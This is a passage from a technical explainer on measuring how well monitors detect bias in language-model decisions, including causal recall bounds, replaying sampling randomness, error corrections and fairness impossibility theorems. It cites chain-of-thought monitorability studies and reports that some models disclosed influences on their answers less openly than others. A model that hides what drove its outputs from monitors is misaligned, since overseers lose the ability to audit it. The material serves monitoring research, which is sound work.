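In the hiring example, N₁ is the share of interview decisions with the B name that the monitor leaves unflagged, and N₀ is the share of all decisions with the A name that it leaves unflagged. One evaluation by Guan and colleagues resembles a bias test. The model has a stored memory of the user that may include details such as gender, and the monitor must detect whether those details influenced the model's recommendations. The monitors in the study read text, but the researchers note that the evaluations also suit monitors that read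 activations.

The score can be misleading when effects are small. In the 60-and-70 example, a monitor that flags one response in seven at random has a T of 1/7, which equals R, so its measured sensitivity is a perfect 1. Both N₁ and N₀ are 6/7, and the score is 0.86. But its causal recall is only 1/7, because it flags attributable rejections no more often than other responses. In the hint example, where R is 0.71, random flagging can score no more than about 0.35.

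Guan and colleagues recommend choosing interventions with large, reliable effects and outcomes that are rare without the intervention. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) releases some of the evaluations and adds a filter that makes the estimates less sensitive to cases dominated by noise.

The random monitor gets a recall of 0 under the lower bound. But a monitor that flags every rejection of someone with a B name and nothing else gets a perfect score under either bound. Its T is 1, so both bounds equal 1, and it raises no flags on interviews or on applications with an A name. It catches every attributable rejection, but as few as 10 of its 70 flags may be right. Any wrong flags don't lower its score because, as Fu and colleagues point out, the false-alarm terms leave out rejections that would have happened anyway.

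An internal monitor could easily learn this shortcut, since activations often encode both the applicant's group and the upcoming decision. Guan and colleagues checked their text monitor for a similar shortcut by writing examples in which a model mentions the intervention but produces the outcome for other reasons. The monitor rarely flagged these examples. An auditor can't write activations by hand, but could feed hand-written reasoning to the model and record the resulting activations.

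Reporting both bounds can change a conclusion. Fu and colleagues used three methods to train three open-weight models to state more clearly how their prompts influenced them, then scored the results with three monitors. The average score rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor when they used the upper bound, and in 26 when they used the lower one. But on one task, a small Qwen model's score rose by 12.45 points with the upper bound and fell by 6.22 with the lower, so an auditor who had only the upper bound would have reported a clear improvement.

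The interventions in these tests were strong enough for the bounds to be informative. Before training, for example, Mistral Small's average score with one monitor was 45.8 out of 100 using the upper bound and 36.6 using the lower. Some papers, such as *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), still report only the upper bound.

Betley and colleagues applied the upper-bound score to the donation bet. They replaced every number in the reasoning with an X so that the monitor, GPT-5.4, couldn't check which side of the threshold the estimate fell on. The monitor almost never flagged a response when the bet was absent or the estimate fell on the bad side. Recent Claude and Kimi models scored lowest, which broadly matched the results on how openly the models disclosed their bias. Every model scored much lower when the monitor read only the final response.

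### Randomness outside the activations

In the 60-and-70 example, the model writes its reasoning first, so each run has its own text and activations. A monitor might be able to use these to distinguish the attributable rejections from the rest.

If the model answers with a single word, a monitor cannot distinguish a biased rejection from any other. The model computes the same activations for the prompt every time, apart from small numerical variation, and the software then draws "yes" or "no" at random. A monitor that reads those activations returns the same score in all 100 runs, so it flags either all 70 rejections or none. If the monitor also read the activations on the answer word, it could identify the decision, but not whether another name would have changed it.

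A better probe wouldn't solve this, because only a random number that never enters the network distinguishes a rejection attributable to the name from any other. The activations may still show that the name raises the chance of rejection from 60 to 70 percent.

### Decisions without randomness

One way to identify attributable responses is to remove the randomness. If the software always picks the likelier word, it gives only one answer to each version of an application, so comparing a matched pair shows whether the difference between the versions changed the decision. Guan and colleagues note that earlier tests of this type typically worked this way. The hiring study by Gao, Jiang and Yan also did, so in each of the 1,396 pairs that GPT-3.5-turbo treated differently, switching to the other name would have reversed the decision.

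Screener One rejects 600 applicants from group A and 700 from group B. It might give every applicant a 60 percent chance of rejection with an A name and a 70 percent chance with a B name. Or it might make fixed decisions in which the name matters for only some applicants. If the decisions are fixed and a B name never helps anyone, exactly 100 of the 700 rejections in group B are due to the name, and an auditor can list them. The group totals are the same in both cases, so an auditor can't use them to tell which kind of screener it is.

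Results from a deterministic system apply only to that system. The application with rejection probabilities of 60 and 70 percent would get a "no" under both names there, so the test would miss the name's effect on sampled decisions. The auditor also has to closely reproduce the original computing conditions, including the batch size and numerical precision.

Another option is to keep the sampling but use applications that the model almost never rejects with an A name. If it never rejects them, every rejection with a B name is attributable to the name, and causal recall equals T. In practice, these applications would come from very strong candidates, and a monitor that does well on them may do worse on borderline candidates, where the decision is more likely to depend on small influences such as a name.

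### Replaying the random numbers

An auditor can also keep the randomness and reuse it. To sample a word, software can add a separate random number gᵢ to the logit zᵢ of each candidate word and choose the word with the largest total:

chosen word = the i with the largest zᵢ + gᵢ

If the random numbers are drawn from a Gumbel distribution, this procedure picks each word with exactly the probability the model assigned to it. If the software stores these numbers, an auditor can change the name, compute the new logits and add the old random numbers to them.

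Suppose the model answers "yes" or "no", and the probability of rejection is 70 percent with the B name and 60 percent with the A name. The logit for "no" then exceeds the logit for "yes" by 0.85 with the B name and by 0.41 with the A name. In one run, the random numbers used in sampling add 0.60 more to "yes" than to "no". The model therefore answers "no" with the B name, by a margin of 0.25, but would have answered "yes" with the A name, by a margin of 0.19, so the rejection is attributable to the name. If the random numbers had added only 0.20 more to "yes", the model would have rejected both versions.

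For yes-or-no answers of this kind, the B name never prevents a rejection when the random numbers stay the same. The share of rejections attributable to the name is therefore exactly R, or one in seven, and the auditor knows which rejections those are.

If the two runs in each pair instead used independent random numbers, the model would reject only the B version in 28 percent of pairs and only the A version in 18 percent. The difference is still ten points, but most of the 28 percent comes from chance. Fu and colleagues warn that comparing arbitrary pairs of runs doesn't show what would have happened to the same response.

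They add that reusing a random seed does not by itself show that both runs had the same randomness. A seed only fixes a sequence of numbers, and the software may use those numbers at different points if one name takes up more tokens than another or the reasoning in one run is a sentence longer. Even with perfect replay, once the two texts diverge, the same random numbers apply to different sentences, and it becomes less clear what they hold constant.

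Replay also assumes a particular way of matching runs. Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed Gumbel sampling for such counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). The method's appeal is that the outcome switches to an alternative only if the change made that alternative relatively more likely. But other samplers can produce the same probabilities and match the runs differently, especially when there are more than two options, and we cannot tell from observed decisions which matching is right. The assumption is easiest to defend when the deployed software uses Gumbel sampling and stored the random numbers it drew, because the replay then shows what that software would have output.

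### Scoring the change in probability

Measuring how much the name changed the chance of rejection may be more useful than identifying which rejections it caused. For a model that answers in one word, two runs are enough to calculate this change exactly. In the example, the change is 0.10, and all 100 runs get that label, including the 30 that end in an interview. An internal monitor can then try to predict the label from the activations without having to guess a random number. An auditor can compare its predictions with the true changes.

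The label describes how the model treats an application, not why a particular run ended as it did. A flag would mean that the name raised this applicant's chance of rejection by ten percentage points, which is enough reason for a person to review the case, although the applicant might have been rejected anyway. This is closer to the motivating-factor rule in Title VII, under which race can unlawfully influence a decision without changing the outcome. Someone still has to choose how large a change in the chance of rejection justifies a flag.

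If the model writes out its reasoning first, the auditor has to average over many full runs. Keeping the reasoning written for the B name, swapping only the name and recomputing the probability of "no" would be quicker, but it can miss bias that affects the reasoning. For example, the B name might lead the model to write that the candidate lacks modern experience. With that sentence in place, the model may reject the application under either name, and the measured effect will be close to zero.

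### Employers and individual rejections

Economists face a similar problem when they test employers for discrimination. Patrick Kline and Christopher Walters (2021), in *Reasonable Doubt*, studied experiments that send a few fictitious applications to each job. An employer that contacts both White-named applicants and neither of the Black-named ones may be discriminating, or the pattern may be chance. Kline and Walters used the results from all the jobs to estimate how much contact rates vary between jobs, then used that estimate to calculate the probability that an employer with a given contact pattern is discriminating.

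In one hiring experiment, the results implied that at least 85 percent of the jobs that contacted both of two White applicants and neither of two Black applicants were discriminating. An estimated 17 percent or so of employers discriminated by race. Sending ten applications to each job would detect 7 to 10 percent of the discriminating jobs and wrongly flag fewer than 0.2 percent of the others.

An auditor can show discrimination much more easily in a language model than in an employer, because the auditor can send the model the same application thousands of times. But Kline and Walters estimate the probability that an employer discriminates, not that a particular rejection was discriminatory. An employer that favours White applicants may still have rejected a particular Black applicant for another reason, and sending that employer more applications would not show why it rejected that applicant.

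Their approach does suggest how to use a limited number of human reviewers. If an auditor has measured rejection rates under both names for many applications, R is the minimum chance that a rejection was attributable. R is 6/7 for an application with rates of 10 and 70 percent, and 1/7 for one with rates of 60 and 70 percent, so reviewers could start with rejections of applications like the first.

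## Estimating a group disparity from many monitored responses

An auditor who can't tell which rejections an applicant's name caused can still measure a gap between groups, because chance errors about individuals tend to cancel out over thousands of responses. Systematic errors don't cancel out, so if a monitor makes more mistakes with one group than with the other, averaging its flags can produce a gap that doesn't exist.

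### From single decisions to a gap

The auditor records each applicant's group, the decision and, if there is a monitor, its score. Averaging the decisions within each group gives two interview rates, p_A and p_B, and subtracting one from the other gives the gap. With n_A and n_B for the numbers of applicants, the usual 95 percent confidence interval is

(p_A − p_B) ± 1.96 × √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

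Screener One interviews 400 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 300 of 1,000 from group B. The gap among these 2,000 people is exactly 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, from 5.8 to 14.2 points, estimates the gap the same screener would produce over many more applicants from the same pools.

An employer that has recorded its decisions and each person's group can check demographic parity with a spreadsheet, without using activations. Replacing the decisions with a monitor's scores would only add errors. If the employer also knows the true outcomes, it can check equalized odds in the same way.

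A monitor is useful when the records are incomplete. If a model writes a paragraph about each applicant instead of giving a yes-or-no answer, the auditor has no decisions to count. But a monitor could flag the paragraphs that rely on a stereotype, and the auditor could compare the flag rates between groups. If nobody recorded the applicants' groups, a probe might estimate them from the model's activations.

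A monitor may also help explain a gap. Screeners One and Two have the same 10-point gap, but suppose a monitor accurately predicts how much a different name would change each applicant's chance of an interview. Its predictions would average 10 points for Screener One and zero for Screener Two.

### How many responses a comparison needs

A test at the 5 percent level reports a gap in 5 percent of samples when there is none. Its power is the chance that it detects a gap that does exist. For 80 percent power, with p̄ for the average of the two rates, the number of applicants needed from each group is

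n = ( 1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) )² / (p_A − p_B)²

An auditor needs about 356 applicants per group to detect a difference between rates of 40 and 30 percent, and about 9,300 per group to detect one between 40 and 38 percent. The name gap in GPT-3.5-turbo is roughly two points, and an employer with a few hundred applicants has little chance of noticing a gap that small in its own records.

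Matched pairs are more efficient. If changing the name alters the decision in 6 percent of pairs, as it did for GPT-3.5-turbo, about 1,200 pairs are enough to detect a two-percentage-point effect. But the pairs measure the effect of the name, not the gap between groups of actual applicants.

Comparing true positive rates takes more data, because the rates include only people with the good outcome. If one applicant in five would do the job well, finding 356 such people in each group takes about 1,780 applicants per group, and someone has to establish how well they would have done. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) shows that with too few labels, estimates of the gap in true positive rates on four real datasets were often two or three times the true gap, or more.

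### When the monitor makes the gap

Suppose a model writes an assessment of each applicant, and 10 percent of the assessments in each group rely on a stereotype. A monitor catches 80 percent of these in each group. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other assessments in group A and 12 percent in group B, perhaps because it reacts to topics that are more common in applications from B.

| Share of all assessments | Group A | Group B |
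|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 10% | 10% |
| Correctly flagged | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Wrongly flagged | 4.5% | 10.8% |
| Flagged in total | 12.5% | 18.8% |

The entire 6.3-point gap comes from the monitor. With about 520 assessments per group, an auditor has an 80 percent chance of finding the gap statistically significant. Collecting more assessments would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error in the estimate.

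The same errors can hide a real gap. If 18.4 percent of group A's assessments relied on a stereotype and group B's share stayed at 10 percent, the monitor would flag 18.8 percent of assessments in each group.

If the auditor knows the monitor's error rates, the correction is simple. With π for the true share of biased responses,

flag rate = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

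π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For group A this is (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75, and for group B it is (0.188 − 0.12) / 0.68. Both equal 0.10, so the false gap disappears.

The auditor must measure the error rates separately in each group. If the auditor instead pools the two groups and uses the average false positive rate of 8.5 percent for both, the formula gives 5.6 percent for group A and 14.4 percent for group B. This correction widens the false gap from 6.3 to 8.8 points because it divides the gap by 0.715.

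Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when comparing two models instead of two groups of people. Language models marked answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying one shared correction to both models put it 33 points behind, and the confidence interval excluded zero.

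The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is also the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula. J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Correcting separately for each model removed the false result, but the new interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful.

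### The cost of measuring error rates

Even in the assessment example, where J is 0.68 for group B, the correction needs many trusted labels. If reviewers check 100 unbiased assessments from that group, their estimate of the false positive rate has a standard error of about 3.2 points. That error alone gives the corrected share, which is 10 percent, a standard error of 4.3 points. Reducing this to one point would take about 1,850 such assessments.

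The formula can give impossible answers when there are very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a judge that checked whether recommended films and products were in a catalogue. For one film dataset, the paper estimated the judge's specificity (one minus its false positive rate) from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

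The confidence interval should therefore account for uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the flag rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this by simulation when estimating how often two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points. The researchers drew new samples of papers and new values for the classifier's error rates 10,000 times, recalculated the corrected share each time, and used the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for such an interval and a way to divide the labelling budget between positive and negative cases.

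An interval like this still depends on the monitor having the same error rates on the unlabelled responses as on the labelled ones. It could be badly wrong if the labelled assessments come from office jobs and most of the unlabelled ones come from warehouse jobs.

The correction also requires labels that reviewers can assign. They can read an assessment and decide whether it relies on a stereotype, but they can't tell which of a model's sampled rejections were caused by a name, so for those an auditor has no true positive rate to put into the formula.

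### Combining many scores with a few trusted labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the trusted labels and uses the monitor only to adjust them. Reviewers label a random sample of responses, and the monitor scores both that sample and all the rest. In a later version called PPI++, the estimate is

estimate = rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flag rate overall − flag rate in the labelled sample)

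Suppose reviewers label 200 of group B's 10,000 assessments and find a stereotype in 24, or 12 percent. The monitor flagged 21 percent of those 200 but only 18.8 percent of all 10,000. The labelled sample therefore probably has, by chance, a higher share of biased assessments than the full set. With λ = 0.4, the estimate is 0.12 + 0.4 × (0.188 − 0.21), or about 11.1 percent.

The 12 percent false positive rate does not distort the estimate here because it raises both flag rates in the brackets equally. The auditor repeats the calculation for group A, using a labelled sample from that group, and then subtracts one group's estimate from the other's.

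The weight λ depends on how informative the flags are. For yes-or-no flags and a large unlabelled set, Fiedler gives the best value as approximately

λ = π(1 − π) × J / ( f(1 − f) )

where f is the flag rate. In the example this is 0.62 for group A and 0.40 for group B. If the flags carry no information, J and λ are both zero and the estimate is just the rate in the labelled sample. A useless monitor therefore wastes effort but doesn't distort the result, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula becomes unstable as J approaches zero.

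With 10,000 monitored assessments in each group, the flags provide a modest gain, making 200 labels about as informative as 370 in group A and 270 in group B. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan-Gladen formula for yes-or-no labels. In Fiedler's biology comparison, however, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points instead of the true 4.8, and its interval missed the true value.

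An auditor can use the same method to estimate how much of a gap comes from the name. Each label is the exact change in the chance of an interview when the name changes, which takes two runs to calculate for a one-word decision. The auditor reruns a random sample of applications with another name and uses the monitor's predictions for the rest. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with the true changes, they can reduce the variance of the estimate by up to 64 percent. But rerunning a one-word decision takes little more compute than making it, so the auditor may do better by rerunning more applications instead of using the monitor. The monitor is more useful when each label takes many long runs or a reviewer's time.

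Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, developed a related method for equalized odds and other criteria that need true outcomes. Within each group, they use the labelled cases to fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the model's score, its decision and any other available information. They then fill in the missing outcomes with the regression's predictions and calculate the group's error rates from the completed data. The estimates approach the correct values as the data grow, even if the regression has the wrong form, provided it includes the score and the decision. In two medical audits, the method cut the variance by about half compared with using the labelled cases alone, as doubling the number of labels would.

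This guarantee depends on choosing the labelled cases at random. A hospital can pick patient records at random for doctors to review, but an employer usually learns how well people work only after hiring them, so its labelled cases are not a random sample of applicants.

### Groups inferred by a probe

American lenders generally may not ask applicants for credit cards or car loans about their race, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses. Such estimates supported a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. An auditor of a language model could similarly use a probe to estimate a person's group from the model's activations, which may encode the group even when nobody recorded it.

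The obvious method, assigning each applicant to the likelier group and comparing interview rates, can give a badly wrong estimate. For example, with Screener Two at the first employer, 60 percent of the people with unbroken employment records belong to group A, and 60 percent of the others belong to group B. If a probe detects only the employment record, it assigns all 1,000 people with unbroken records to A, and the screener interviews 600 of them. It assigns the other 1,000 to B, and the screener interviews 100. The estimated gap is 50 percentage points, although the true gap is 10.

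Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain this exaggeration with a similar example in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. One group makes up 70 percent of the first neighbourhood and 30 percent of the second. The true gap in approval rates is 40 points, but assigning everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood gives an estimated gap of 100 points.

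They propose keeping the probabilities. With q for the estimated probability that an applicant belongs to group A and D for the decision (1 for an interview, 0 for a rejection), the group's rate is

rate for A = Σ qD / Σ q

The rate for group B uses 1 − q in place of q. For Screener Two, q is 0.6 for people with unbroken records and 0.4 for the others. Group A's rate is (0.6 × 600 + 0.4 × 100) / 1,000, or 40 percent, and group B's is 30 percent, so the estimated gap of 10 percentage points is exactly right.

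The weighted method is right here because Screener Two treats people with the same employment record alike, whatever their group. The method can fail when people with the same q are treated differently depending on their group. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood, and the true gap is 10 points. Assigning people to the likelier group gives an estimate of 46 points, and weighting gives 18.

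Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications that recorded the applicants' race, estimating race from neighbourhood alone. Assigning people to groups exaggerated the gaps, and weighting understated them. Raising the probability required for assignment from 0.5 to 0.9 made the exaggeration worse and left 63 percent of applicants unassigned, up from 6.5 percent.

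The weighted method suits language models because the prompt contains all the information they have about an applicant. If an auditor knew the correct probability of group membership given the whole prompt, the method would be unbiased. A real probe only approximates that probability, but this is good enough if its probabilities add up to the right number of group A members among the people interviewed, and also among those rejected. An auditor can check this by asking a random sample of applicants which group they belong to.

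The check has to use the employer's own applicants. At the second employer, people with each kind of record are split evenly between the two groups, so q should be 0.5 for everyone. If the auditor reuses the first employer's values of 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted method again gives a ten-point gap, although the true gap is zero.

Without an assumption about how decisions relate to groups, an auditor who doesn't know each person's group usually can't determine the exact disparity. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) consider an auditor with two datasets, one linking decisions to proxies such as surnames and the other linking proxies to groups. They proved that these data don't determine the gap in interview rates unless, for almost every value of the proxies, either the group or the decision is certain. They also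 derived formulas for the largest and smallest gaps that fit the data.

At the first employer, with the employment record as the only proxy, the true gap could be anywhere from 30 points in favour of group B to 70 points in favour of group A. A better probe narrows the range. Suppose it sorts applicants into two equal sets, each 95 percent correct, with interview rates of 39.5 and 30.5 percent. The gap could then be anywhere from 1 point in B's favour to 19 points in A's. These limits cover the worst case, in which nearly all the decisions about misclassified people go the same way.

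Knowledge of the model can replace some of the missing data. If an auditor establishes that Screener Two uses only the employment record, the group can affect its decisions only through that record, and the range shrinks to a single value, 10 points.

### Monitors built for sequences of decisions

The calculations so far treat the data as one finished batch, but a deployed system keeps producing decisions. Computer scientists have built monitors that update an estimate of fairness after each decision. These monitors read a stream of events such as "applicant from group A, interview". Each event must include the person's group, but the monitors don't need access to the model or its activations.

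The monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* return an interval and a confidence level after every event. The guarantee can be pointwise or uniform. A pointwise monitor with 95 percent confidence has at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong at any given moment, but its chance of being wrong at least once can approach 100 percent as it keeps running. A uniform monitor with the same confidence level has at most a 5 percent chance of ever being wrong. An employer that checks the gap after every applicant and acts on the first alarm needs the uniform guarantee. In the paper's most general method, the uniform interval after 10,000 events is about 2.5 times as wide as the pointwise one.

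That method allows parts of the system's state to be hidden, such as an applicant's credit score. It models the system as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. The chain's probabilities must stay fixed, and the chain must already have settled into its long-run behaviour. The auditor must also know an upper limit τ on its mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the starting state stops mattering. For the frequency of a pattern of two consecutive events, the 95 percent confidence interval after t events is about ±√(66τ/t). Even if τ is 1, it takes about 166,000 events to get within two percentage points, whereas an ordinary interval for a single rate would need at most about 2,400 independent applicants for the same precision. If the whole state is visible, the paper describes another method that needs fewer assumptions and gives tighter intervals.

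Fixed probabilities are a strong assumption because decisions can change the people the system later judges. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that lends to two groups at equal rates. If one group defaults more often, its members' credit scores fall, and the average scores of the two groups move apart.

Their monitor estimates the current difference between the averages. It needs to observe each person's group and score, the bank's decision, and whether the person repaid. It also needs a change function, which gives the effect of each event on the group's average. If a repayment raises one person's score by 1 point and the group has N members, the average rises by 1/N.

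Screener Two could have a similar effect, since people it rejects may stay unemployed longer and so have larger gaps in their records when they next apply. To monitor this, an auditor would need to know how much each rejection adds to the gaps in a group's records, which is much harder to specify than a change in a credit score.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) show in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a monitor can't reliably estimate the long-run average of a system's outcomes without assumptions about how the system changes. It can still report the average of past outcomes exactly, because it has observed them all. Their counterexample is a series of coins that always land tails until some unknown step and heads from then on. Before the switch, the record is identical to that of a series that lands tails forever. An employer faces this problem if its software supplier can replace the model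 without notice.

*FairMon* focuses more on ease of use. An auditor can write demographic parity as a one-line rule, and the tool raises an alarm whenever the observed gap exceeds a chosen tolerance. The rule can cover the full history or a recent window, and the auditor can pull estimates towards a prior value while data are scarce. But the alarm can go off by chance, especially with a short window, so the auditor should also calculate a confidence interval.

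The choice of time window can matter a lot. The developers applied the tool to the content moderation decisions that the Google Play Store reported to a European Union database for December 2025. Software alone handled more than 90 percent of the cases in English and Italian throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80 percent but came close to 100 percent at weekends, a pattern that a single monthly average would have hidden.

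An operator could feed an internal monitor's flags into any of these tools, but their guarantees would then apply only to the flag rates. If the internal monitor wrongly flags more responses from group B, a runtime monitor would correctly report the gap in flags, but the auditor would still have to correct for the internal monitor's errors.

### Comparing sets of open-ended responses

Career advice or a character reference may differ between groups in ways that nobody thought to train a monitor to flag. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents *FiSCo*, a method that looks for any consistent difference in meaning. It compares a set of responses about one group with a set about another, using prompts that are otherwise the same.

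To compare two responses, a language model splits each one into separate claims and checks whether the other response supports them. The similarity is the share of all the claims that have this support. If two pieces of career advice contain five claims each, and six of the ten have support in the other text, the similarity is 0.6.

Two responses to the same prompt also differ by chance, so *FiSCo* compares similarities between groups with similarities within each group. The test statistic is

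t = (mean similarity between groups − mean similarity within groups) / √( s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂ )

where s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the two sets of similarities and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of pairs. A strongly negative value means that responses about different groups are less alike than responses about the same group. With ten responses per group, there are 100 pairs between groups and 90 within them.

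Xu and colleagues tested whether *FiSCo* could detect when two sets of responses came from different personas. It was correct 70 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the next best method. But the personas differed in more than their group. In one question, the woman was a recent graduate and the man had over ten years of experience. The test therefore measures how well *FiSCo* detects differences in advice, some of which would be justified.

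They then applied it to nine language models, using prompts that differed only in the name or age. The share of prompts with a significant gender difference ranged from 5 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet to 32 percent for Llama 3 8B. A valid test at the 5 percent level would flag about 5 percent of prompts even if a model had no bias, so Claude 3 Sonnet's 5 percent is not evidence of bias.

The false positive rate may be higher than 5 percent, because the formula treats the 190 similarities as independent even though they come from only 20 responses and one unusual response affects 19 of them. An auditor could avoid this problem by shuffling the group labels among the 20 responses many times and checking how often the shuffled data give a difference as large as the real one.

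A significant result also doesn't show which group got the worse advice, or whether either did. Someone has to read the claims that differ.

### Disparities in combinations of groups

A system can have equal rates by race and equal rates by gender and still treat some combinations very differently. Suppose there are 500 applicants in each of four subgroups, with these interview rates:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
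|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| Women | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Men and women | 35% | 35% | 35% |

An auditor who checked only race and gender would find no gap. Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018).

With two attributes, the solution is to check all four subgroups, but this takes more data. Detecting a difference between rates of 40 and 30 percent takes 712 applicants in total when the auditor compares only two groups. Four subgroups make six pairs, and if the auditor makes the test stricter to allow for six comparisons, detecting the same difference takes about 550 applicants per subgroup, or 2,200 in total.

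The number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of attributes. A subgroup's definition can require, exclude or ignore each yes-or-no attribute, so ten attributes define 59,048 subgroups. If there were no disparities, testing each subgroup against everyone else at the 5 percent level would still produce nearly 3,000 false alarms on average. Many subgroups would also contain only a few people.

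Checking subgroups one at a time soon becomes impractical. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a subgroup with a large disparity is as hard as the standard machine learning problem of finding a simple rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method solves this problem in every case, even for quite simple kinds of rule. But ordinary learning algorithms often do well on real data, so an auditor can use one to search for badly treated subgroups. The auditor can then use fresh data to confirm any disparity the search finds, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

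Choosing which applications to test can also help, because a random sample may include very few people from the smallest subgroups. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) studies an auditor who selects applications from an unlabelled pool, submits them to the model and estimates the largest disparity across many groups. The estimate is signed, so it also shows the direction of the disparity.

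When the auditor relies on a monitor's flags instead of recorded decisions, the monitor's error rates can also differ between subgroups. A monitor with equal false positive rates by race and by gender might still raise far more false alarms about women from group B, so the auditor would need trusted labels from every subgroup the audit compares.

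## What the fairness impossibility theorems imply for a monitor

An auditor who knows every applicant's group, decision and true outcome can calculate all the group statistics exactly and still be unable to call the model simply fair or unfair. When base rates differ between groups, the common fairness criteria conflict, so a model that meets one generally has to violate another. Researchers proved two versions of this result at about the same time. Both apply to the model being monitored and to the monitor itself, which makes mistakes when it sorts responses into biased and unbiased.

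### Calibration and balance

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered systems that score each person's chance of having some property, such as being able to do a job well. They examined three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, in a slightly stricter form than before: among the people in each group with a given score, the share who have the property equals that score.
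- Balance for the positive class: people who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who lack the property get the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions extend equalized odds from yes-or-no decisions to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three conditions can hold at the same time only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

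The proof is short. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members who lack the property, and y the average score of those who have it. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to p, so

(1 − p)x + py = p

Balance means that people without the property have the same average score, x, in both groups, and people with the property have the same average score, y, in both groups. If the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2, calibration requires x + y = 1 in the first group and 4x + y = 1 in the second. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone with the property scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

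If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation and many solutions exist. For example, the system could give everyone the base rate as their score, which meets all three conditions but is useless. Equal base rates make the conditions compatible, but a model can still violate them. Screener Two violated both equalized odds and calibration in one of the second employer's scenarios, where the base rates were equal.

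Adjusting the data to equalise base rates does not reliably solve the problem either. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to do this. Traditional measures then indicated parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10 percent.

### Chouldechova's identity

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved a version of the impossibility theorem for yes-or-no predictions. It replaces calibration with predictive parity, which requires positive predictions to have the same precision (also called positive predictive value, or PPV) in both groups.

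In a group of N people, the model makes N × p × TPR correct positive predictions and N × (1 − p) × FPR wrong ones. By the definition of precision, the ratio of wrong to correct positive predictions is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate (TPR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. When PPV and TPR are both 0.8, the false positive rate is 0.20 at a base rate of 0.5 and 0.05 at a base rate of 0.2.

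A model screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 500 applicants would do the job well, and the model interviews 400 of them. In group B, 200 would do the job well, and it interviews 160. For 80 percent of the interviews in each group to go to capable applicants, the model must also interview 100 of the other 500 applicants from A and 40 of the other 800 from B. An applicant who would not do the job well is therefore four times as likely to get an interview in group A as in group B.

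Equal base rates are again an exception. So is a model that makes no false positives, since its PPV is 1 and its FPR is 0 in both groups. Such a model can still make mistakes. For example, it could interview half of the capable applicants from each group and nobody else. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem does not allow this exception, because calibration also covers the people the model rejects, and a larger share of them would be capable in group A than in group B.

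Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. A group's interview rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the gap between their interview rates is

(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR)

With unequal base rates, this is zero only if capable applicants are no more likely to get an interview than the others.

### The COMPAS dispute

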